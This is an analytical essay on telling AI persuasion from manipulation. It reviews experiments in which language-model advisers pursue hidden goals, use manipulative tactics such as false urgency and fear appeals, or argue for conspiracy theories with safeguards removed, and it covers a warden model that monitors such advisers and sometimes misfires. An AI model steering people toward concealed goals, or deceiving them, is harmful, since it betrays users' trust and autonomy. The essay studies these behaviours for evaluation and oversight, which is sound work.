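A critic doesn't have to argue for the other side. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second AI system that reads a person's conversation with an AI as it happens and privately warns the person when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block messages or see the first system's private reasoning, and in this experiment it was the weaker model.

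Each of 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser: which job candidate, business strategy and investment fund to choose, and how much access to give a programming assistant to their files. In two of the four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Advisers achieved their hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden's effect was weakest for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

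The warden also made people less likely to follow honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 points. When people discussed the strengths of two job candidates with an honest adviser, the warden too often treated the discussion as steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's wish to avoid the worst possible loss and suggested that an honest adviser who recommended the highest average return might be manipulating them. Wachowiak and colleagues could call this a mistake because they had told participants to maximise their returns. Outside the experiment, someone might reasonably accept a lower average return to avoid a serious loss, and the warden's advice would suit that person better than the adviser's.

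### What an experiment on plans or values would measure

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and even the controversial COVID-19 claims were about facts. The accuracy figures therefore show whether critics help people find errors of fact or reasoning, but not whether a critic would help the councillor with the part of her verdict that depends on values.

An experiment on plans could ask judges for predictions instead of a single verdict. The councillor could state the probability p that the hospital will fill its nursing posts within two years, once before hearing a critic and once after. If o is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, her error is (p − o)², and the average over many predictions is called the Brier score. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies,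 so their probabilities after hearing a single persuasive consultant were less reliable than if they had always said 50%. A lower score after hearing the critic would show that the critic had improved the councillor's forecasts, but not that she had chosen the better plan.

For values, an experimenter could adapt Saunders and colleagues' method and plant a tactic instead of an error. Supporters of both plans would first agree that some tactic is illegitimate, such as quoting a doctor out of context. Some residents would read an honest case for the hospital, and others would read the same case with the tactic added. Let a and b be the shares of each group who support the hospital, and let a′ and b′ be the shares in two similar groups who also hear a critic. The critic has reduced the tactic's effect if

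|b′ − a′| < |b − a|.

Suppose that 50% of readers support the hospital after the honest case and 65% after the manipulative one. With a critic, the figures are 40% and 42%. The critic reduced the tactic's effect from 15 points to 2, which the experimenter can measure without knowing how anyone should vote. The critic also lowered support among readers of the honest case by 10 points, and the experiment can't show whether a good reason or a new exploit caused that. A critic who frightened nearly everyone into opposing the hospital would also shrink the difference between the two groups. The experimenter would therefore need to test an equally able critic on the case for the clinics and count how often each critic accused an honest case of manipulation.

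Liu and colleagues' main result already has part of this form. They applied each tactic to both the true and the false side, so they could calculate the 8.6-point shift without using the culprit's identity. The same calculation would work for the hospital and the clinics. Wachowiak and colleagues came closest to testing plans, but they built a better choice into each task. None of the experiments described here asked people to choose between competing values. An experiment that did would still need both sides to agree about the tactic beforehand. They might agree about the misquoted doctor, but probably not about the story of the woman who died.

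## Experiments in which AI systems change people's minds

An experimenter who plants a tactic in an argument has to decide beforehand which tactics are illegitimate. Some researchers have listed such tactics and counted them in persuasive messages from AI systems. Others have counted the factual claims in such messages and checked whether they were true. If either count separated exploits from arguments, the council could settle the dispute about the clinic adviser by reading the transcript.

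### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. An AI system persuades people rationally when it gives them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates them when it exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair their decision-making.

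They also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Someone might use good arguments to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal, not knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient. The process respects the parent's judgment, but the outcome is harmful. Manipulation does some harm even if it leads to a good decision, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for herself. Councillors who disagree about the hospital could therefore agree that flattery had harmed their colleague, so process harm is a promising way to identify an exploit without a true label.

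El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven benefits of exercise while making a client ashamed of his body. The client may start exercising for both reasons, and neither he nor the coach may know which one mattered.

### Counting eight tactics

Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, could influence people's decisions about public policy, investments and health supplements. The experiment involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

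Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 on a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. The researchers then assigned them to one of three conditions. In the first, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, they gave it the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. In the third, participants read cards that also argued for only one side.

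The team measured the process by having a second language model look for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying other groups, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the participant's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They measured the outcome by recording whether participants changed sides or moved at least halfway from their starting position to the end of the scale they already favoured. They also offered participants choices that seemed real, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

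But changing sides isn't necessarily harmful. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause real harm, let alone the "significant harm" that the EU's AI Act requires before it prohibits manipulation, so they used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy. They call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments can produce the same changes. The experiment therefore measured whether the model persuaded people, but the policy questions had no correct answers by which to judge whether it should have.

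The table compares the model with the cards using odds ratios. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Among participants who began on the other side of a policy question, about 46% changed sides after talking to the model that had only a goal, compared with 31% after reading the cards. The odds are 0.84 and 0.46, which gives a ratio of 1.83.

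| Outcome | Model told to use tactics | Model given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Strengthened view, policy | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Changed sides, finance | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Strengthened view, finance | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| Changed sides, health | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Strengthened view, health | 1.04 | 0.73 |

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its messages when told to use them and in 8.8% when given only the goal. But there was no statistically significant difference between the two conditions in any of the policy outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often the tactics are used does not consistently predict success.

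The evidence for that conclusion comes from only part of the experiment, because the team counted tactics only in the policy conversations. In those, about 49% of opponents changed sides when the model was instructed to manipulate. The difference between 49% and 46% is small, but with groups of this size the true difference could be as much as 10 points. The instructions did make the model more successful on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health, including changing sides on health. Nobody counted the tactics in those conversations, so it is unknown whether the tactics were responsible.

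People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it vilified others or cast doubt on other sources. This doesn't show that frightening people makes them harder to persuade, since the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Participants who discussed policy with the model rated its helpfulness at about 4.2 out of 5 whether or not it had been instructed to manipulate them, so their satisfaction would have been a poor guide to which version they had talked to. They rated it slightly less balanced when it had those instructions (3.5 compared with 3.7), although it argued for one side in both conditions.

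### Deciding what counts as a tactic

Several of the eight definitions depend on the merits of what the model tells people, so an observer who tries to measure only the process still has to judge part of the argument. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as causing excessive negative emotion by exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. The council therefore couldn't classify the adviser's story of the woman who died without deciding how much fear is justified. Calling an emotion objectively faulty raises the same difficulty. The definition of vilifying a group includes blaming it "unfairly", and a promise is false only if the promised result is very unlikely.

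False urgency is easier to identify, because anyone can check whether the council must vote this week. Tactics that resemble good reasons are harder to classify. The second language model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but on a set of difficult examples it matched two people's labels only 57% of the time.

The researchers also measured agreement on a small number of difficult examples using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement with experts was 0.15 for the language model and −0.046 for laypeople. The model was closer to the experts than laypeople were, but neither agreed with them much. A count is of limited use to a divided council if people can't agree on what to count, and they are likely to disagree most about the examples that matter.

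### The number of claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They gave the models different strategies, including telling stories, appealing to a person's moral values, and giving facts and evidence.

The instruction to provide information worked best, moving people's opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. On average, each extra factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Information was therefore the most effective visible feature, and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition associates it with rational persuasion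 as long as the facts are relevant and the evidence is trustworthy.

The model's claims were often less accurate when it was more persuasive. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to provide information, compared with 78% when it was given other strategies. The team also trained a program to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose each reply. With the smaller set of openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The second result is another example of how selecting for assent can reduce merit.

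False claims probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models that made more claims seem to have run out of accurate ones, and people gave the extra claims about the same weight as the others.

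*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a conversation about something unrelated. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI system increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

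The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Because the researchers imposed the limit themselves, this comparison is better evidence than a correlation, but the limit changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims.

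Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants had almost no ability to tell which persuaders were inaccurate, as the correlation between the share of false claims and a participant's sense that the persuader had lied was 0.05. False and true claims were equally strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot.

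Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade people more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last sounds much like an exploit, and even that can be reasonable. If the councillor knows most of the adviser's claims are true and assumes it isn't hiding as many for the other side, 37 claims should usually move her more than 12. If she makes a mistake, it may be about how the adviser chose its claims.

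### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories and into them

An earlier experiment seemed to show that AI persuasion favours the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with 2,190 people who believed them. The model replied to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later. According to Scimex's news page about the study, *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

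That result fits two explanations: good arguments persuade people because they are good, or any confident, detailed and personal argument persuades people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers had to ask a model to argue for the other side.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

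| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the size of the rise and the size of the fall was not statistically significant. Participants who talked to a model arguing for the theory also rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. For average changes of this size, the likelihood ratio of having been persuaded is therefore close to 1, so a participant could learn almost nothing about whether the theory was true from being persuaded. The 2024 result is still good evidence that accurate arguments can correct false beliefs, but it isn't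 evidence that people changed their minds because the arguments were accurate.

Very large changes may be more informative. With the safeguards removed, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people when the model argued against the theory and in 7% when it argued for it. The scale may explain some of this difference, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40. Any remaining difference could mean that only true arguments tend to overturn a view completely.

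Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief when it promoted a theory by about two thirds, and left the fall when it argued against one almost unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model told to promote the theory did not, and it often argued against it instead. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model. GPT-5.2, which had no such instruction, mostly argued against the theories it was asked to promote and lowered belief by 14 points. So developers can make a model more persuasive for true conclusions than for false ones, even though listeners are not more easily persuaded of true conclusions on their own.

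Checking each claim still wouldn't catch every exploit. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points when it argued for the theory. It could select suggestive facts, leave out their context and combine true statements to imply something false, much like the advertisement that Sunstein describes. The accuracy of the individual claims was a better sign of merit than the listener's reaction, but it didn't show that the whole argument was sound.

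The researchers also tested a correction. After a conversation that promoted a theory, they told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, corrections after conversations that argued against the theory left the reduction in belief intact. Replies thus reversed the effect of bad arguments but not of good ones, as the critic definition predicts. However, the researchers relied on fact-checks to decide which claims to correct, and learning that an AI has deceived them may change people's minds even without the rebuttals.

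The difference was clearer in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither model's increase was statistically significant. People may think more carefully before speaking publicly, which would make willingness to share a useful sign of reflection. But fear of looking foolish may also keep people from posting, even when they have just accepted a surprising truth.

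### What a count could tell the council

The council could count how often an adviser invents deadlines or makes promises it can't keep. It could then compare the counts when the adviser has the same hidden goal but different instructions, or when it talks to people who resist and people who don't. A difference would be evidence about what the adviser does to win agreement, and both sides could accept that evidence if they had agreed beforehand on which tactics to count. Counting tactics would also show process harm in conversations where the adviser persuaded no one, which a measure based only on changed minds would miss.

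A high count of the eight tactics wouldn't show that they changed the councillor's verdict, because she might have ignored the adviser's appeal to guilt and been convinced by the patients' records. The adviser could also give her 37 true claims, all chosen to favour the hospital, without using any of the tactics, so a low count wouldn't show that it had been fair. Fact-checking could test claims about death rates and staffing, but not the claim that better surgery matters more than a familiar nurse.

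None of these counts shows whether a participant would approve of her new view after considering it properly. These experiments mostly measured agreement within minutes of a conversation, and the follow-ups mostly measured the same opinion again. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects may have shrunk because people reconsidered and rejected what they had heard, or because they forgot it, which can happen with good arguments too.

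To measure reflective endorsement, researchers would have to do more than wait. They could show participants the transcript with its false claims and tactics marked, let them hear the other side, and then ask what they now believe and whether they approve of how they came to believe it. Costello and colleagues' correction comes closest, but it came immediately after the conversation and dealt with claims a fact-checker could rate. Akbulut and colleagues explained the deception to participants only after recording their final opinions, so the results can't show how many people would have changed their minds back.

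## Historical cases of rejected truths and accepted errors

Experiments on persuasion follow people for minutes or, at most, months, but scientists and mathematicians have sometimes argued over a claim for decades before evidence settled it. Because we now know who was right in these disputes, we can ask how the tests for an exploit would have come out while careful people still disagreed.

The main reason to consider historical cases is the argument from surprising truths. When someone accepted such a truth early, most experts thought it absurd, and their objections might have talked her out of it even though nobody had exploited her.

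### The three doors

In September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's question about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car, and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a door the contestant didn't pick, reveals a goat, and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, because the first door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and the remaining door has a 2/3 chance.

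Suppose the contestant plays 300 times. The first pick will be right in about 100 games, and sticking wins those. In the other 200 or so, the contestant has picked a goat. The host then has only one goat left to reveal, so the door he leaves closed must hide the car, and switching wins.

According to Chance's *Monty Hall and the 'Leibniz Illusion'*, the biostatistician Steve Selvin had already posed and solved the puzzle in 1975 and named it after Monty Hall, the host of *Let's Make a Deal*. Several colleagues disputed his solution, and the argument ended after he sent in a formal proof. Vos Savant's column had a much larger audience. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports her estimate that she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing, with close to 1,000 signed by people with PhDs. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, told her that each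 remaining door had a chance of 1/2 and asked her to confess her error.

*Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* (Weiner) quotes vos Savant's count of the letters, in which 92% of those from the general public and 65% of those from universities were against her answer. People who agree with a column seldom write in to say so, so these percentages are a poor measure of what readers or mathematicians thought. Experiments give better figures. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) cites cross-cultural research in which 79% to 87% of people stuck with their first door. Most people also think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize, which gives them no reason to stick, but they expect to regret a loss more if they caused it by switching. More people switched when a computer made the first pick.

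### The host's rule

Vos Savant's critics overlooked a gap in the question, which describes what the host did once but doesn't specify that he always opens a losing door and always offers a switch. Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and the host reveals a goat behind door 3 and offers a switch. The table gives the chance of seeing this under three rules the host might follow.

| Host's rule | If the car is behind door 1 | If the car is behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
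|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens a losing door that the contestant didn't pick | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens either of the other doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Offers a switch only if the first pick was right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The two doors started out equally likely, so the last figure in each row is the second figure divided by the sum of the first two. Under the first rule, that is 1 ÷ (½ + 1), or 2/3. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* notes that this answer also assumes the host chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats.

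Hall showed Tierney how much the rule matters. At Hall's dining table, Tierney won four cars in ten games by sticking and eight in ten by switching. Hall then reread the column and noticed the gap. In the games that followed, whenever Tierney picked a goat, Hall opened that door and ended the game. Whenever Tierney picked the car, Hall offered a switch, and once he offered up to $5,000 not to switch, to make the other door seem valuable. Tierney kept following vos Savant's advice to switch, so he lost whichever door he picked.

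The contestant sees the same open door under all three rules, just as a listener hears the same three heads whether the reporter is honest or leaves out the tails. The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that, strictly speaking, nobody can answer the question without knowing the host's motivation. Vos Savant accepted this but said her critics hadn't raised it. Most of them had understood the game as she did but got the odds wrong.

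### What convinced the doubters

Many of them changed their minds. Agreement with vos Savant rose from 8% to 56% among readers and from 35% to 71% among academics by the end of 1992, according to her own figures, as reported by Priceonomics. Sachs wrote again to admit his mistake.

Verbal explanations had mixed success. Vos Savant asked readers to imagine a million doors, with the host opening all but one of those they hadn't picked. In Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*, the writer accepted the answer after hearing a version with 100 doors, but "only reluctantly", because the even odds still felt right. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson, 2015) describes experiments in which between 30% and 50% of people preferred their first door even after 98 of the other 99 had turned out to be empty. Those who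 switched still tended to call the odds even.

Paul Erdős, one of the best-known mathematicians of the twentieth century, heard the puzzle in 1995 from his friend Andrew Vazsonyi. Vazsonyi (1999), in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, quotes Erdős's first response to the answer: "No, that is impossible, it should make no difference." Vazsonyi drew a decision tree, a diagram of every sequence of choices and outcomes, but it didn't convince Erdős. An hour later he came back, irritated, and demanded a reason. Vazsonyi then simulated 100,000 games on a computer. Erdős reluctantly accepted the result but complained that he still didn't see why it was true. A few days later he telephoned to say that the mathematician Ron Graham had explained it and he now understood. Vazsonyi couldn't follow Graham's explanation, and he writes in *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem* that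 he had never seen a single explanation convince many people.

Erdős accepted the answer before he accepted a reason for it, and experiments suggest that many people never understand the reason. Tubau and colleagues cite a study in which, after about 250 games, only one person in 17 could describe the best strategy, with no clear sign of knowing why it worked. Herbranson and Schroeder, in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave six pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys and a reward of grain. The birds switched in 36% of games on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. Six students who played 200 similar games went from 57% to 66%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The pigeons had far more practice, so the comparison is unfair to the students, but the pigeons' results show that an animal can learn the right choice without any argument for it.

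People understand the answer better when an explanation sets out the structure of the problem. In 2003, Krauss and Wang tested a wording that had people consider every arrangement of the prize and count cases instead of working with probabilities, among other changes. *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang (2003, Journal of Experimental Psychology)* reports that 38% of the 34 people who read this wording justified the answer correctly, compared with 3% of 67 others.

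### Hand-washing, continents and ulcers

The doubters in the next three cases needed new evidence as well as a better explanation.

In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, concluded that doctors and students were carrying something from dissected corpses to women in labour. About one mother in ten had been dying in their clinic, mostly of childbed fever, far more than in the neighbouring clinic staffed by midwives. He made everyone wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Carl Levy, who ran a maternity hospital in Copenhagen, doubted that enough matter could collect around a student's fingernails to kill a patient. Others had long blamed the air or the season. The death rate had always fluctuated, so the first few months of results were weaker evidence than they look now, and Semmelweis could not say what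 the harmful matter was. Most authorities were still unconvinced when he died in 1865. Opinion changed over the next two decades, as Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery spread and Louis Pasteur found bacteria in patients with childbed fever.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. Jeffreys was right about that, and Wegener had no better mechanism to offer when he died in 1930. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, when magnetic surveys showed new sea floor forming at mid-ocean ridges and spreading outwards.

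Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported in the early 1980s that patients with stomach ulcers usually carried a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Many doctors believed that stomach acid would kill bacteria and blamed ulcers on excess acid and stress. Critics also pointed out that bacteria might settle in a stomach that was already damaged, and that many healthy people carried them. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer. A trial he and his colleagues published in 1988 provided stronger evidence. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still had the infection and in 21% of those whose treatment had cleared it. In 1994, an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

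### A proof that passed inspection

In 1879, the English barrister and mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that bordering countries differ. He imagined the smallest map that needed five. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Without that country, the map is smaller and needs only four colours. When the country is put back, a colour is free for it if its neighbours use three or fewer. If they use all four, one can free a colour by swapping two of the colours along a connected chain of countries.

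Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map sometimes needed two colour swaps at once for a country with five neighbours. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which either swap works alone, but doing both gives two bordering countries the same colour. The conclusion was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, building on Kempe's method. Comparing readers' beliefs with the true answer would therefore have missed the flaw in Kempe's proof.

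### Applying the tests at the time

An input has to persuade someone to count as an exploit. Semmelweis didn't persuade Levy, so Levy's case tests nothing, and it is more useful to imagine someone who accepted each claim early. This matters most for the reflection criterion, which does not class vos Savant's column as an exploit for anyone who rejected it at first. But a reader who accepted the answer at once, then read Sachs's letter and gave in, would have reversed her first verdict, so the criterion would class the correct column as an exploit.

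The table shows the estimated result of each test for such a convert. "Flagged" means the test would have counted the argument as an exploit or as misleading. "Reflection" means a month of thought with the evidence then available, and "critics" means people as able as the author.

| Argument | Reflection | Critics | Irrelevant changes | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vos Savant, 1990 | Cleared if she plays the game, otherwise doubtful | Doubtful in words alone, cleared with trials | Flagged | Cleared |
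| Semmelweis, 1847 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown | Cleared |
| Wegener, 1915 book | Doubtful | Flagged | Unknown | Flagged |
| Marshall and Warren, 1984 | Doubtful | Flagged until the 1988 trial | Unknown | Cleared |
| Kempe, 1879 | Cleared | Cleared until 1890 | Unknown | Cleared |

Kempe's faulty proof holds up best under reflection and criticism. An able reader could have studied it for a month and become more confident, and nobody then had an objection that would have changed her mind. Someone persuaded by Wegener, however, had no answer to Jeffreys's objections. These two results suggest that reflection and criticism, when limited to what people knew at the time, partly measure how well an argument fits expert opinion at the time.

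Not every doubtful or flagged result should count as a failure, though. In 1984, a careful doctor had good reason to suspend judgment about whether the bacteria caused ulcers. If a critic had made a convinced doctor uncertain again, her reasoning would have improved even as she moved away from the truth. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that Marshall and Warren had exploited her. The critic criterion makes that mistake easy because it doesn't distinguish an incomplete argument from one that works by a trick.

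Of these cases, only the Monty Hall problem has given researchers much chance to test how irrelevant changes affect people's judgments. Saenen and colleagues describe an experiment in which the eliminated box either stayed on the screen with the label "empty" or disappeared. More people switched when it stayed. The difference in display is not a reason to switch, but its effect counts equally against the correct verdict and the popular one.

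Selection of evidence gives the most mixed results. Semmelweis first tried changing the position in which women gave birth and the route of the priest who visited the dying, and he dropped both ideas when the deaths continued. He kept the theory that fitted the death rates. Marshall and Warren examined 100 consecutive patients, which left them little room to choose favourable ones. Kempe wanted a valid proof, and vos Savant would presumably have given another answer if the odds had been different. The geologist Philip Lake complained in 1922 that Wegener was advocating a cause and ignoring whatever told against it. Lake was partly right, and this selection made Wegener's evidence weaker than its quantity suggested. But Wegener was right that continents move, so treating one-sided selection as enough to establish an exploit would have meant rejecting a surprising truth.

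### How long to reflect, and with what evidence

R(t, E) is the verdict a person reaches after thinking for time t with evidence E. An hour alone with the puzzle did not change Erdős's mind, but seeing the results of the computer's 100,000 games did, the same day. In his case, increasing E affected the verdict more than increasing t.

Even then, the number of games matters. Tierney's 20 games, with four wins from sticking and eight from switching, are about 4.9 times as likely if vos Savant is right as they are if sticking and switching each win half the time. A sceptic who gave her answer a 10% chance should raise that only to about 35%. Winning 67 of 100 games by switching would be about 360 times as likely if she is right, and should make the same sceptic about 98% sure. A reasonable person could therefore still hold the wrong answer after a reflection procedure that allowed an evening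 with a few cards, but probably not after one that allowed a whole weekend.

Kempe published every step of his proof, so the evidence E was complete from the start, and finding the error required only more time t or a more suspicious reader. Wegener's converts, however, could not have learned what lay on the ocean floor through reflection alone. Suppose Jeffreys had persuaded a convert to abandon continental drift in the 1920s, and the convert had lived to see the magnetic surveys. The reflection criterion would have classed Wegener's book as an exploit in the 1920s and cleared it after the surveys, even though the text was the same.

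Setting t and E to whatever it takes to reach the truth would avoid this, but on a factual question the verdict R would then match the true label, which people don't have when they need the test. The councillor in the clinic case has a month before the vote. Her colleagues can find out whether she would still hold her view after that month, but they should describe the result as what she would think after a month, not as her verdict on reflection.

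It is more practical to ask whether the person making the argument has told others how to check it. Vos Savant asked schools to try the game, and tens of thousands of students did. Any hospital could have tried chlorinated lime. The 1988 trial could have disproved Marshall's theory, and Kempe printed the steps of his proof, which let Heawood find the flaw. Kempe's case shows that inviting checks doesn't make a claim true, but his openness distinguishes him from Hall, whose trick worked only while Tierney didn't know the rule. The clinic adviser could pass this test on death rates, though not on values, by naming the records that would prove it wrong.

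### The claims that nobody remembers

Semmelweis, Wegener, Marshall and Warren are famous because they turned out to be right. People mostly forget the rejected claims that were false, so a list of famous cases makes rejection look like a sign of truth. Suppose scientists hear 1,000 startling claims, of which 20 are true, and reject 10 of the true ones and 950 of the false ones. Only 10 of the 960 rejected claims, or about 1%, are true. The figures are invented, but they show how experts could reject half of all surprising truths and still be right about nearly everything they reject. Expert rejection can't define an exploit, because experts sometimes reject surprising truths, but that gives the councillor no reason to ignore it as evidence. An adviser who answered every objection by mentioning Semmelweis would be using a misleading sample.

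An accepted error can be listed as a historical case only after someone finds it. Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem is listed because Heawood examined it and found a flaw. Errors that still convince everyone are missing, so nobody can count how often faulty arguments are accepted.

Hindsight also affects the table above. Someone who knows about bacteria will easily see Levy's doubts as stubborn, and someone who has seen Heawood's map may think Kempe's readers were careless. Researchers could reduce this bias by removing the names and dates from old disputes, including some in which the dissenter was wrong, and asking people who don't recognise them to apply the tests. The three-door puzzle already comes close to this, because new people meet it every year without knowing the answer.

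In all five cases, something outside the argument eventually settled the question: a count of cars won, a death rate, magnetised rock, ulcers that stayed healed, or a map that broke the rule. Moral reforms that most people once rejected are different, because the people who now judge them are those the reformers persuaded, or their descendants.

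## Moral persuasion and conversion

People who look back on a successful moral reform mostly hold the values the reformers spread. The councillor may be in the same position after her hour with the adviser. If the adviser changed what she cares about, she will judge its arguments by values she got from those arguments.

A small calculation separates this from a change of belief. Suppose the hospital would save L lives a year and cost the villages N home visits from a nurse, and the councillor treats one life as worth w visits. She should then support the hospital if

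w × L > N.

She begins with L = 2, N = 5,000 and w = 1,000, so she favours the clinics by 5,000 to 2,000. The adviser could change her mind by showing her records that L is really 6. It could also leave L and N alone and persuade her to treat a life as worth 3,000 visits. An audit might find a mistake in L, but it is hard to say what an audit of w would examine. Few people have such a number in mind, though anyone who chooses between the two plans has to weigh lives against visits somehow.

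### Reason and persuasion

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson built a theory of ethics on this difference. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in attitude when one is for something, the other is against it, and neither will let the matter rest. A union and a company might agree about the cost of living and the firm's profits but still disagree in attitude about a wage increase. Stevenson thought that moral disputes nearly always involve both kinds of disagreement, but that only the disagreement in attitude makes them moral. According to his theory, a form of what philosophers call emotivism, someone who calls a plan good may be describing it but is mainly expressing approval and inviting the hearer to share it.

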